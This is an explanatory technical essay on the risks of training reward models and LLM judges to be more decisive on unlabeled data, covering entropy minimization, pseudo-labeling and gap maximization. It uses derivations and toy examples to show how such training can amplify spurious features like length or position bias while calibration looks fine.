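# Risks of training evaluators to be more decisive on unlabeled data

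## What decisiveness means for an evaluator, and why it is trained without labels

Developers of language models use other models, called evaluators, to grade what their models write. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and is usually trained on human comparisons between responses. A judge is a language model instructed or further trained to pick the better of two responses or decide whether one response is correct. A verifier checks correctness, sometimes one reasoning step at a time. Some researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers that compute a grade from a larger model's internal activations.

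Evaluators have the most influence during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model called the policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process can involve little human input. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, the RLHF stage uses the prompts from a public preference dataset but not its human labels. An openly available reward model supplies every reward, and a penalty discourages long answers. Evaluators are also used outside reinforcement learning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes using them to pick the best of several sampled answers and to filter the texts on which a later model will train.

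Some tasks need no learned evaluator because a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run unit tests on code. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers have no exact checker. If people cannot check the work either, the evaluator's grade may be the only one available. According to the paper, DeepSeek-V4's developers have the policy itself grade responses against a rubric, while Kimi K3's developers use a judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidates through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The paper also notes that neither developer reports whether the judge's stated confidence can be trusted.

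### From scores to verdicts

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that A is better than B as

p = sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The score gap, or margin, is m. Its sign gives the verdict, and its size gives the verdict's strength. A gap of 0 gives p = 0.50, which is a tie, while a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. If a judge returns a probability directly, the gap is m = ln(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of the same formula.

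Developers train a reward model on labeled pairs by minimizing the average of −ln sigmoid(m), where m is the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the one the annotator rejected. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this standard loss. The loss shrinks as m grows, so ordinary training also widens the gap between scores, but the annotator's label determines which response should score higher.

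The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change the result. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. Multiplying the scores by a number greater than one does change the result, because it widens every gap.

### Entropy, accuracy and calibration

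Entropy measures how uncertain a verdict is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy of a verdict with probability p peaks at 0.69 nats for a tie (p = 0.5) and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. An evaluator is decisive if the average entropy of its verdicts is low, meaning that they lie far from a tie, whether or not they are right.

Accuracy on pairs is the share of pairs on which the sign of m agrees with the label. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge's labels matched human votes on about 68% of roughly 155,000 pairs from Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. Accuracy doesn't measure how strong a verdict is, so a correct verdict at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99.

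Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct verdicts. When a calibrated judge gives cases a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*). For comparisons, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) requires that when a model gives probability p to one item beating another, the item wins in a fraction p of such cases. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between mean prediction and observed frequency across bins, weighted by bin size.

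A well-calibrated evaluator is not necessarily useful. If the order of the two responses is random, a judge that returns 0.5 on every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which response is better. Thies and colleagues found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to score well on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, though the relationship was loose. The correlation was among the weakest for mathematics, possibly because one small mistake there makes a right answer wrong, whatever the model's confidence.

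Measuring accuracy or calibration requires labels, but entropy can be computed from the evaluator's outputs alone, so it can serve as a training target on unlabeled data. "Sharpening" here means any training that raises decisiveness without labels, whether by lowering entropy, training on the evaluator's own verdicts, or widening its score gaps.

### More confidence, same ranking

Suppose a judge gives p = 0.60 on some pair. The score gap is about 0.41 and the entropy is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum. Multiplying all of the judge's scores by five raises the gap to 2.03 and p to 0.88, and reduces entropy, the measure of uncertainty here, by nearly half to 0.36 nats. Accuracy doesn't change, because the ranking within every pair stays the same.

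The multiplication does change calibration, but whether it improves it depends on how often the judge's verdicts are right, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Raising the judge's 0.60 verdicts to 0.88 makes it overconfident by 28 points if those verdicts were right 60% of the time, but corrects its underconfidence if they were right 88% of the time.

Temperature scaling, a standard repair, performs this operation using labels. It divides every gap by a number T, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit a labeled sample. (Multiplying by five is T = 0.2.) Afrin and Shihab prove that no strictly increasing adjustment of this kind changes how well a judge ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The right T can differ by task, even for the same judge. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, fitted temperatures for JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities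 and no text. On RewardBench, an earlier relative of the benchmark above, the fitted temperature sharpened the probabilities (T = 0.65). On JudgeBench, a set of harder correctness questions, and HaluEval, a test of whether answers contain invented facts, it softened them (T = 2.15 and 4.45). On fresh items, only the HaluEval correction helped, and the other two made the probabilities slightly worse. So even with a small labeled sample, the researchers could not reliably tell whether to sharpen or soften the probabilities.

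Unlike multiplication by five, real sharpening changes the model's weights and may flip some verdicts, for better or worse. The multiplication still shows that an evaluator can satisfy an entropy objective without learning anything about the responses.

In practice, some judges are decisive but barely more accurate than chance. Li and colleagues give a clear example. They asked three judges whether each of 200 general-purpose responses contained a hallucination, with no reference text to check against. The sample was balanced, so guessing would score 50%. The judges agreed with the human labels on 53.5%, 54% and 56% of the responses, with a mean confidence between 0.91 and 0.96. For JEV, confidence was no better than chance at separating right rulings from wrong ones. The sample is small, however, and the rulings concern single answers.

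The same study also shows why people find sharpening plausible. Across 4,850 judgments on the three benchmarks above, JEV was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98% of the time when its confidence was 1. But this compares different items, most likely easy ones and hard ones, so it gives no reason to think that raising the confidence on a hard item would make the verdict on that item more likely to be right.

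### Spurious features and distribution shift

An evaluator can also be confident for the wrong reasons. A teacher with a tall stack of essays may start giving higher marks to the longer ones. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it affects the verdict but does not make the work better. Li and colleagues measured something similar with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. Style swayed some evaluators much more than others. JEV picked the better answer 85.4% of the time when both answers shared a style, but 76.6% of the time when the worse answer was written more elaborately. On those misleading pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that *Rufus-Air* uses, managed 70.6%, while GPT-6 dropped only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

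Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A baking judge who learned on sponge cakes at village fairs and now ranks restaurant desserts has this problem, and may feel just as sure whether or not the old standards still apply. Liu and colleagues collect several measurements of the effect. In one experiment, a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% on familiar data to 65.7% when the experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. In another, a step-by-step verifier trained on mathematics carried over fairly well to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history.

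### Why leave out the labels

Some researchers hold that a policy learns faster when its rewards are spread out, which is one reason to want a decisive evaluator. Another is that confident verdicts can save money. Li and colleagues built a two-stage system that accepts JEV's verdict when its confidence clears a threshold and otherwise pays for a verdict from GPT-6. On 1,610 held-out pairs, the system sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. A more decisive JEV would send fewer pairs to GPT-6 and so cost less. But if training made JEV more decisive without making it more accurate, the system would save just as much money while accepting errors that the threshold used to catch.

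Labels would tell the two cases apart, but they are expensive. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human preference pair at about $1.30 and a machine-made one at between one and two cents. They estimated the cost of commissioning human pairs from crowdworker costs reported in 2022 and counted only labor, so the true ratio could be quite different. Labels on individual reasoning steps cost even more, because experts must go through each solution line by line.

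Paid human labels are also noisy. Wang and colleagues' 2024 report on reward modeling cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. AI labels are cheaper, but in the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, the label on each machine-made pair was the majority vote of 32 rulings by an AI judge, so the data can be no better informed than that judge.

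Even good labels become outdated. Developers typically train a reward model once, on a fixed collection of responses, and then use it to train a policy whose responses change with every update. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data, and the reward model becomes least reliable on the responses the policy produces most often during optimization. New labels would help only until the policy drifted again.

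Agnihotri and Kapoor measured one case, using a judge their company built. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labeled solutions from other models, froze it, and used it to train a small policy on mathematics problems. The judge performed well over the full problem set. But on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed before training, the judge's average estimated probability of a correct answer was 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17.

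People cannot label some tasks at all. The JEV study illustrates the difficulty. A human adjudicator rechecked 26 HaluEval answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently judged wrongly, and found that the evidence did not support the benchmark's label in 24 of them. The adjudicator could establish this because the evidence was short and appeared next to the answer. Nobody can do the same check on a long proof that no available expert can follow.

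### Where information about quality could come from

Label-free training can work, by its developers' measurements. During reinforcement learning, Wang, Wu and colleagues updated a reward model on its own gradings of the policy's new responses, and its average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a step-level verifier from a language model's own token probabilities. It located the first wrong step in a solution up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model used as a judge. Their objective includes a bonus for higher entropy to stop the verifier from settling too early, so label-free training need not involve sharpening.

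Still, the objective alone can't explain the gains. An evaluator's verdicts on a set of unlabeled pairs could all be right or all be wrong. The prompts, responses and scores would be identical in both cases, so an objective computed from those alone would have the same value and prescribe the same update. Afrin and Shihab prove a related result for single answers. They construct two situations that look the same without labels, with answers correct 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any procedure without labels must report the same probability in both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

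That proof allows no assumptions about how correctness relates to what the procedure can see, but in practice people are willing to make some. An evaluator that has been pretrained and has learned from some labels already does better than chance on many tasks. If its firmer verdicts are also its better ones, training may be able to use them to improve the rest. The data can also contain information about which response is better. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes earlier work that trained a text reward model by treating the real continuation of a web page as the better response and a continuation from elsewhere in the training batch as the worse one. No annotator labeled the pairs, but the way the researchers built them determined which response should win. An objective that rewards only firmness has no such information. It relies on whatever already moves the evaluator's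 scores, so we need to know when that is quality and when it is something else.

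## How three training objectives push a judge's scores apart

The usual sharpening objectives are entropy minimization, pseudo-labeling (training a judge on its own verdicts) and gap maximization, which directly widens the difference between two responses' scores. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses gap maximization as one step of a larger procedure. All three objectives strengthen whatever verdict the judge already gives, but they differ considerably in which pairs' scores they change most.

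### Origins in semi-supervised learning

The ideas behind these objectives come from semi-supervised learning, which trains classifiers on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. One early method builds on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two categories with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest labeled example. In this literature, that distance is called the "margin"; it is related to the score gap m but is not the same quantity. Vladimir Vapnik proposed measuring the distance to the unlabeled examples as well, and *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines* (Joachims, 1999) applied the idea to sorting documents.

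In a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* (edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006), Joachims later explained why this can work. Suppose only two of six short documents have labels. Words like "nuclear" and "physics" occur together in some documents, and words like "basil" and "salt" in others. The boundary with the most room on either side runs between the two topics, so it sorts the other four documents correctly. The method relies on the categories forming separate clusters. It helped most in text classification with few labels, but Joachims also cites a study of protein function in which it did significantly worse than an ordinary support vector machine.

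Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, replaced distance with entropy. They showed that unlabeled examples drop out of a classifier's standard likelihood, so they carry no information about the labels unless the modeler assumes some connection. They assumed that the categories barely overlap, and subtracted the average entropy on unlabeled examples, weighted by a number λ, from the usual labeled objective. In simulations with two well-defined clusters, average error fell from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had every label. In another simulation, the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster. Tuning on the labeled examples then drove λ close to zero, and the method did about as well as training on the labels alone.

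Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) brought a simpler version to deep networks. At every update, the network's most probable category for each unlabeled image becomes the training target. The weight on these targets rises gradually from zero. With 600 labeled handwritten digits, the method reduced test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) uses the term "self-sharpening" for methods in which a single model labels its own training data this way.

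### The push on a single pair

We treat the score gap m of one unlabeled pair as a number that training can adjust freely. The push on m is how much a small training step changes the gap, per unit of step size. It equals the slope of the objective at m, with the sign chosen so that the step improves the objective.

For entropy minimization, the slope follows from the chain rule. The derivative of H(p) with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which is just −m. The derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). Entropy therefore changes with the gap at the rate −m p(1 − p), and lowering entropy pushes the gap by

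m p(1 − p).

The push is zero at a tie because m is zero. Far from a tie, it shrinks toward zero because p(1 − p) does. It is largest at |m| ≈ 1.54, where the predicted winner has a probability of about 0.82.

Pseudo-labeling uses the standard reward-model loss, with the judge's verdict in place of the annotator's. If q = sigmoid(|m|) is the probability of the predicted winner, the loss is −ln q, and the push toward that winner is

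1 − q.

The push is largest right next to a tie, where it approaches one half. A gap of 0.001 caused only by numerical noise gets almost the full push, so the judge can end up firmly preferring one of two equally good responses.

A confidence threshold stops pseudo-labeling from pushing on near-ties. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps a pseudo-label only if its probability is at least 0.8. Since ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, this removes every pair whose score gap |m| is below 1.39. The push on the remaining pairs starts at 0.20 and shrinks as the gap grows. The result looks much like entropy minimization, which also does little near a tie and pushes hardest at a gap of around 1.5.

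Gap maximization raises sigmoid(|m|), which is q itself. Its push toward the predicted winner is

p(1 − p).

This objective differs from unthresholded pseudo-labeling only in raising q instead of ln q. Both push the scores apart hardest when they are nearly tied, but this objective pushes half as hard there.

| Score gap m | Probability of predicted winner | Entropy minimization | Pseudo-label, no threshold | Pseudo-label, threshold 0.8 | Gap maximization |
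|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.025 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Lee describes pseudo-labeling as in effect equivalent to entropy minimization. Both push a pair's scores in the same direction and toward the same end point, and in Lee's experiment the average entropy on unlabeled digits fell from 0.035 to 0.007. But when the two scores differ by only 0.1, the push from pseudo-labeling is about 19 times as large. On unlabeled data with many near-ties, the two methods would therefore push hardest on different pairs.

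In their chapter of the 2006 volume, Grandvalet and Bengio describe a training procedure that connects the two. Each unlabeled example gets a sharpened copy of the model's own prediction as its target. For a pair of responses, the target is sigmoid(m/(1 − λ)), and the push is the target minus the current p. With λ = 0, the target equals the prediction, so the push is zero. With λ = 0.8, the gap m is multiplied by five, so a verdict of 0.60 gets a target of 0.88, as in the previous section's multiplication example. As λ approaches 1, the target becomes a hard pseudo-label.

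He and colleagues warn that training on all of a model's pseudo-labels, with no filter, produces a model that performs the same as the original. This is true of soft labels equal to the model's own probabilities, because they don't move the scores. Hard labels do move the scores, as the table shows, and training on one pair's hard label can change the verdict on another pair.

*Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* (Zhang and Boykov, 2023) found that the usual pseudo-label loss is sensitive to label errors, and proposed swapping the label and the prediction in the formula. For a pair with a soft pseudo-label y, the push from the swapped loss is p(1 − p) ln(y/(1 − y)). An uncertain label of 0.5 has no effect, while under the usual loss it would pull a confident verdict back toward a tie. If y is the judge's own current probability, the swapped loss gives exactly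 the entropy push, m p(1 − p).

### Why a wrong verdict gets the same push as a right one

In each of these formulas, reversing the sign of m changes the direction of the push but not its size. For example, if response A is better and the judge has m = 1.5, entropy minimization pushes the gap up by 0.22, which reinforces the correct verdict. With m = −1.5, the same-sized push lowers the gap and reinforces the judge's mistake.

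By contrast, training with a label corrects the same mistake, and the correction is stronger when the judge is more confident in its error. The labeled loss pushes the gap toward A with strength 1 − sigmoid(m), which is 0.82 at m = −1.5 and 0.98 at m = −4.

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) gives an example with five categories. A classifier assigns an image probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, but the image belongs to the second category. Entropy minimization may drive the first probability to 1.0, which would reduce the correct category's probability from 0.3 to 0.

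### How a verdict can flip

If each pair had its own adjustable gap, none of these objectives would change a verdict. But a real judge scores all pairs with the same parameters, so widening the gap for one pair also changes the gaps for others, which can flip their verdicts.

The effect is easiest to see in a judge whose score is a weighted sum of features. Let d be the list of feature differences between the two responses in a pair, so that m = w · d for a list of weights w. A training step of size η changes the gap of pair i by

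η Σ f(m_j) (d_i · d_j),

where the sum runs over all pairs j in the training batch and f is the push from the chosen objective. The term for pair i itself always points in the direction the verdict already leans. The verdict can flip only if the terms from other pairs outweigh it. For a neural network, the formula holds approximately for small steps if d_i stands for the gradient of the gap with respect to the network's parameters.

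A toy judge gives a response 0.5 for each point of correctness and 0.6 for each hundred words. In pair 1, response A is one point more correct than B but a hundred words shorter. The gap in scores (A minus B) is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the judge narrowly picks B, the wrong response. In pair 2, the responses are equally long and A is three points more correct, so the gap is 1.5.

Under entropy minimization, training on pair 2 raises the weight on correctness, which raises pair 1's gap by 0.67η. Training on pair 1 itself lowers that gap by only 0.05η, so a step of η = 0.2 is enough to correct the verdict. With unthresholded pseudo-labels, pair 2 raises the gap by 0.55η but pair 1 lowers it by 0.95η, so the judge becomes more confident in its mistake. A threshold of 0.8 removes pair 1 from the batch, and the update from pair 2 alone corrects the verdict. Under gap maximization, pair 2 raises the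 gap by 0.45η and pair 1 lowers it by 0.50η, so the judge becomes slightly more confident in its mistake.

Methods that leave near-ties alone and let the confident pairs decide can also make the judge worse, though this example seems to favor them. If pair 2 is instead two equally correct responses, one of them 250 words longer, its gap is again 1.5. Entropy minimization now raises the weight on length and lowers the gap of pair 1 by a further 0.56η. A threshold would not prevent this. Had the judge narrowly picked the right response in pair 1, this update could have flipped it to the wrong one. The confident pair has the same gap and gets the same push in both versions, and only the feature that produced the gap differs.

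### Degenerate solutions

A judge can make nearly all its verdicts firm in several ways that have nothing to do with the quality of the responses.

One way to lower entropy is to inflate the scale of the scores, as the multiplication by five did. Multiplying the scores by a factor slightly above one lowers a pair's entropy at the rate m² p(1 − p), which is positive unless the pair is an exact tie. Training on any untied pair therefore pushes the scale up, whether the verdict is right or wrong, even though different pairs may push the feature weights in different directions. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) identifies such inflation as a shortcut that entropy minimization can take in classifiers.

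A limit on the size of the weights stops the classifier from reducing entropy simply by enlarging them. For a linear classifier whose labeled examples can be perfectly separated, Grandvalet and Bengio prove that the minimum-entropy solution approaches the boundary with the largest possible margin as the limit grows. Intuitively, when the weights are large, an example's entropy falls roughly as |m| times e^(−|m|), so the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of the total. The classifier can lower the total only by turning the boundary away from them. This links entropy minimization to the transductive support vector machine, which assumes that the empty space lies between the true categories, but the judge can't learn from the limit which empty space that is.

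Another degenerate solution gives every input the same answer. In *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, Gomes, Krause and Perona (2010) point out that a classifier trained only to minimize entropy can do so by removing decision boundaries until whole categories disappear. Joachims ran into the same problem with support vector machines for text classification, where putting all the unlabeled documents in one category typically gives a larger margin than any other labeling. His algorithm therefore fixes the share of documents in each category at the start and only swaps labels between a positive and a negative document. Later experiments with image classifiers produced this kind of collapse.

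For a judge, the equivalent is always choosing the response in the first position. A prompted pairwise judge, which reads both responses together and returns the probability that the first is better, can do this by returning 0.99 every time. A judge that scores each response separately and subtracts cannot, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of m. If such a judge gave every response the same score, all its verdicts would be ties, which is the worst possible outcome for a sharpening objective.

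He et al. train most of their reward models in the pairwise form and randomize the order of the responses to reduce position bias. This works well with human labels, since the better response is equally likely to come first or second. It is less safe with pseudo-labels, because if the judge picked a response for coming first, training on the pair in the same order reinforces that preference. Reshuffling the pair after labeling would turn the preference into noise. A judge can also read each pair in both orders and use half the difference between the two log-odds as its gap, which cancels out a fixed preference for the first position.

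Subtraction does not stop a reward model from ranking responses by one easy feature. Suppose a reward model scores each response as its word count times a large constant. On every pair of responses with noticeably different lengths, its verdict is nearly certain and its entropy is close to zero. The same would be true of a reward model that counted bullet points or compliments, on pairs where those counts differ.

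Under the update formula, the weight on a feature grows by the sum, over all pairs, of the push times the difference in that feature. The features most likely to dominate the judge's scores are therefore those that vary a lot between responses and already tend to match the judge's verdicts, because their weights grow fastest. Length often has both properties. Correctness may vary less visibly, and a model may need many features together to represent it. Chen and colleagues use a similar idea when they define a shortcut as a pattern that an extremely simple network can learn and that lowers the loss without improving performance on new data.

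Thresholds remove some of the bad updates, but Chen and colleagues argue that they don't fix the underlying problem, because the objective on the remaining examples still has the same degenerate solutions. If a judge ranks by length, a threshold may even select the pairs that differ most in length, since the judge is most confident about those.

### The balance term

Some methods add a term that penalizes a classifier for using one answer too often. Let p̄ be the average of the predicted probabilities over the whole dataset. Information-maximization methods train the classifier to maximize

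H(p̄) − average of H(p).

The first part, the balance term, is largest when the classifier uses all categories equally often. The second part makes individual predictions decisive. Zhang and Boykov trace the combination of the two to 1991 work by Bridle and colleagues, who derived it as an estimate of the mutual information between inputs and predicted categories, a measure of how much the prediction depends on the input.

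With two categories, a classifier that always assigns 0.5 to each gets a score of 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. A classifier that always picks the first category with full confidence gets 0 − 0 = 0, so collapse now scores no higher than total indecision. A classifier gets the maximum score of 0.69 when it is fully confident and splits the data evenly between the two categories.

Any confident, even split reaches that maximum. Gomes and colleagues note that when many categories are available, a classifier can also maximize the objective by giving every data point its own category, so they add a penalty for complicated boundaries. Liang and colleagues use the balance term to adapt an image classifier to a new kind of picture, freezing its final layer and retraining the layers below. They found that the objective could still match images to the wrong category, so they average the features of the images in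 each predicted category and relabel every image according to the nearest average. Their full method raised the best average accuracy on Office-Home, a standard test of such adaptation, from 67.6% to 71.8%.

The balance term can also help a prompted pairwise judge. If a coin flip decides which response comes first, the better response is first about half the time, so a judge that always picks the first response is wrong on about half the pairs that have a better response. The coin flip makes the assumption of balance true, so the term penalizes a real error.

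For a judge that subtracts scores, the term has nothing to correct. Whatever the judge ranks by, its probability for A over B and its probability for B over A add up to one. Each order is equally likely, so the expected probability that the first response wins is

½ p + ½ (1 − p) = ½

on every pair. A reward model that ranks by correctness has an average verdict of one half, and so does one that ranks by length or at random. The balance term is at its maximum of 0.69 in all three cases, and what remains of the objective is plain entropy minimization.

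In a finite batch, the average will differ from one half by chance. With 64 fully confident verdicts, the typical deviation is about 0.06, which lowers the balance term by less than 0.01. The term then produces a small push in a direction that depends on the coin flips that ordered the pairs and contains no information about the responses.

A developer could balance something other than position. Gomes and colleagues let the user replace the even split with any expected distribution over categories. In the same way, a developer could require the longer response to win a chosen share of the time, which would stop a reward model from ranking by length alone. But longer answers may really be better on some tasks, so the right share is not guaranteed to be one half. The developer would have to estimate it from labeled pairs or assume it.

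## When confidence follows quality and when it follows a spurious feature

Most methods that learn from unlabeled data assume that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. Chapelle and colleagues state this cluster assumption in the introduction to their volume. An equivalent assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary between classes lies where data are sparse, because a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster. Handwritten digits fit the assumption well. A shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 would be a very thin zero, which people rarely write, so few examples lie between the two classes.

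Sharpening relies on the same assumption, since lowering entropy moves the boundary away from the data. A judge's boundary is the set of pairs it scores as ties, and the correct boundary is the set of pairs whose responses are equally good. Sharpening should therefore work best when few pairs are close in quality.

### Two responses from one policy

In reinforcement learning, both responses in a pair often come from the same policy answering the same prompt. Let f be the probability density of the quality of those responses. If the two samples are independent, the gap d between their qualities has the density

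g(d) = ∫ f(x) f(x + d) dx.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, g(d) is at most ∫ f(x)² dx, which is g(0). So the density of the quality gap is highest at zero, whatever the shape of f. The correct boundary therefore lies where the data are densest, the opposite of what the cluster assumption requires. Pooling many prompts doesn't help, because the density peaks at zero for each of them.

The argument also applies to anything else a judge might measure in a response, such as its length or number of bullet points. If the judge scores responses separately and subtracts, the score gaps are most densely concentrated at zero, whatever the judge's parameters. Training therefore can't create an empty region around ties and can only shift the judge toward features on which the responses are more spread out.

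Tasks with right and wrong answers have clearer groups, but most pairs may still have no winner. If the policy solves a problem with probability r, two attempts are both right or both wrong with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is at least one half and is 82% at r = 0.9. If correctness is the only criterion, those pairs are ties, but sharpening still pushes their scores apart.

The peak's width depends on how much the policy's answers vary, so the argument doesn't show that near-ties always dominate. It does suggest that unlabeled pairs from one policy carry less information than unlabeled digits. In their chapter of the same volume, Grandvalet and Bengio cite statistical results showing that, for some mixtures of two classes, unlabeled examples become less informative as the classes overlap more.

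A developer could get better-separated pairs by taking one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. The density argument no longer applies, because the two responses come from different distributions. But the two models' responses probably also differ in length, formatting and tone, and a judge could separate them by those features instead of by quality.

### A judge that drifts from quality to length

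A small example shows what can happen when there are no clusters. A linear judge computes the score gap

m = a q + b s,

where q is the true quality gap between two responses and s is their length gap. Both are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other. The variance of q is 1 and the variance of s is 4. The judge starts with a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, so it depends mostly on quality. It picks the better response with probability

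½ + (1/π) arctan(a / 2b),

which is about 88%. The 2 in the formula is the standard deviation of s.

When the scores are small, p(1 − p) is close to one quarter, so the entropy push m p(1 − p) is about m/4. The update formula from the previous section then gives the speed at which each weight changes:

da/dt = average of (m/4) q = a/4

db/dt = average of (m/4) s = b

Each weight grows exponentially, at a rate equal to one quarter of its feature's variance. The weight on length starts at one fifth the size of the other weight but catches up at t = (4/3) ln 5 ≈ 2.15, when both are 0.086. By then the judge has become more confident, but it picks the better response only 65% of the time.

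| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Picks the better response | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 88% | 51% |
| 0.086 | 0.086 | 65% | 54% |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 60% | 57% |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 53% | 75% |

The last row goes beyond small scores, but the pattern there is exact. With independent normal features, the average quality gap and the average length gap among pairs with a given score gap m are both proportional to m, so each weight's growth rate is its feature's variance times a factor that both weights share. The objective changes only this shared factor, so entropy minimization, pseudo-labeling and gap maximization all move this judge's weights along the same path at different speeds. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would leave the judge unchanged at first, because almost none of its score gaps reach the 1.39 needed for that confidence.

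Calibration is a misleading measure of progress during training. The judge starts out badly underconfident, with 88% accuracy and a mean confidence of 51%. As training continues, confidence rises and accuracy falls until they meet at about 58%, where the judge is almost perfectly calibrated but has lost 30 points of accuracy.

The outcome depends on the variances, which depend on how the judge represents its inputs. If it measured length in units twice as large, the variance of s would be 1 and the starting weight 0.02. The judge would start with the same verdicts, but both weights would grow at the same rate and accuracy would stay at 88%. If quality varied more than length, sharpening would improve the judge. A neural network learns its own internal scales, and nothing guarantees that quality gets the largest scale.

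### When self-training removes the spurious feature

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves the opposite result for a different kind of data. The paper studies a linear classifier with the score w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, where x₁ is the signal and x₂ is a spurious feature that correlates with the label in the labeled data but not in the unlabeled data.

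They make three sets of assumptions:

- **Signal.** The two labels are equally common. The signal comes from a mixture of single-peaked distributions that are neither too wide nor too narrow in any direction. These must be well separated, meaning that some classifier using the signal alone has an average loss below a fixed bound. Here the loss is exp(−|score|), which is small when scores are far from zero. The condition holds if the center of every component is far enough from zero.
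- **Spurious feature.** In the unlabeled data, x₂ is normally distributed around zero and independent of both the signal and the label.
- **Starting classifier.** With the full list of weights scaled to length 1, the weights on the signal must have length at least ½. The variance that x₂ adds to the score must be below a small constant, which is 0.03 or less depending on the shape of the signal. The starting loss must also be below the bound used for the signal.

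Each training step makes a small update to lower exp(−|score|), a proxy for entropy, and then rescales the weights to length 1. Pseudo-labeling gives identical updates in this setting if the classifier relabels the data after every step. Under these assumptions, Chen, Wei and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious feature falls below any chosen ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With a finite sample, the number of unlabeled examples needed grows as 1/ε⁴.

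This theorem doesn't bound the final accuracy, but a second one does when the signal is a single number normally distributed around +γ or −γ. In that case, training converges to the best possible classifier if the starting error is low enough.

If the signal's contribution to the score is fixed at μ, the spurious feature x₂ adds random noise to it. When μ is far from zero compared with the noise, the noise raises the average loss, because moving the score toward zero raises the loss more than an equal move away from zero lowers it. Training therefore shrinks the weight on x₂. When μ is close to zero, noise in either direction lowers the loss, so training increases the weight. Whether the weight grows or shrinks overall depends on which kind of example dominates.

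In the length example, the quality gap has a single peak at zero, so pairs of the second kind dominate. Rescaling the weights would not fix that judge. Its score gap is normally distributed whatever the weights are, so the average loss depends only on the gap's variance. If the norm of the weights is fixed, the variance is largest when all of the weight is on response length.

Suppose instead that one response is always better by the same amount, so q is either +1 or −1. Setting a = 3 and b = 0.6 keeps the original five-to-one ratio. This judge is right 99.4% of the time, and most of its score gaps lie near +3 or −3. Entropy minimization now reduces the weight on length, at an initial rate of about 0.16 per unit of training time.

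Dividing both weights by 60 brings back a = 0.05 and b = 0.01. The judge's verdict on every pair stays the same, so it is still right 99.4% of the time. But its scores are now tiny, so the weight on length grows at a rate of 1, as it did in the first example. By the time the two weights are equal, accuracy has fallen to 69%. So even with perfectly separated classes, the scale of the scores alone can determine whether sharpening removes a spurious feature or strengthens it. Assuming a small starting loss rules out the version with tiny scores.

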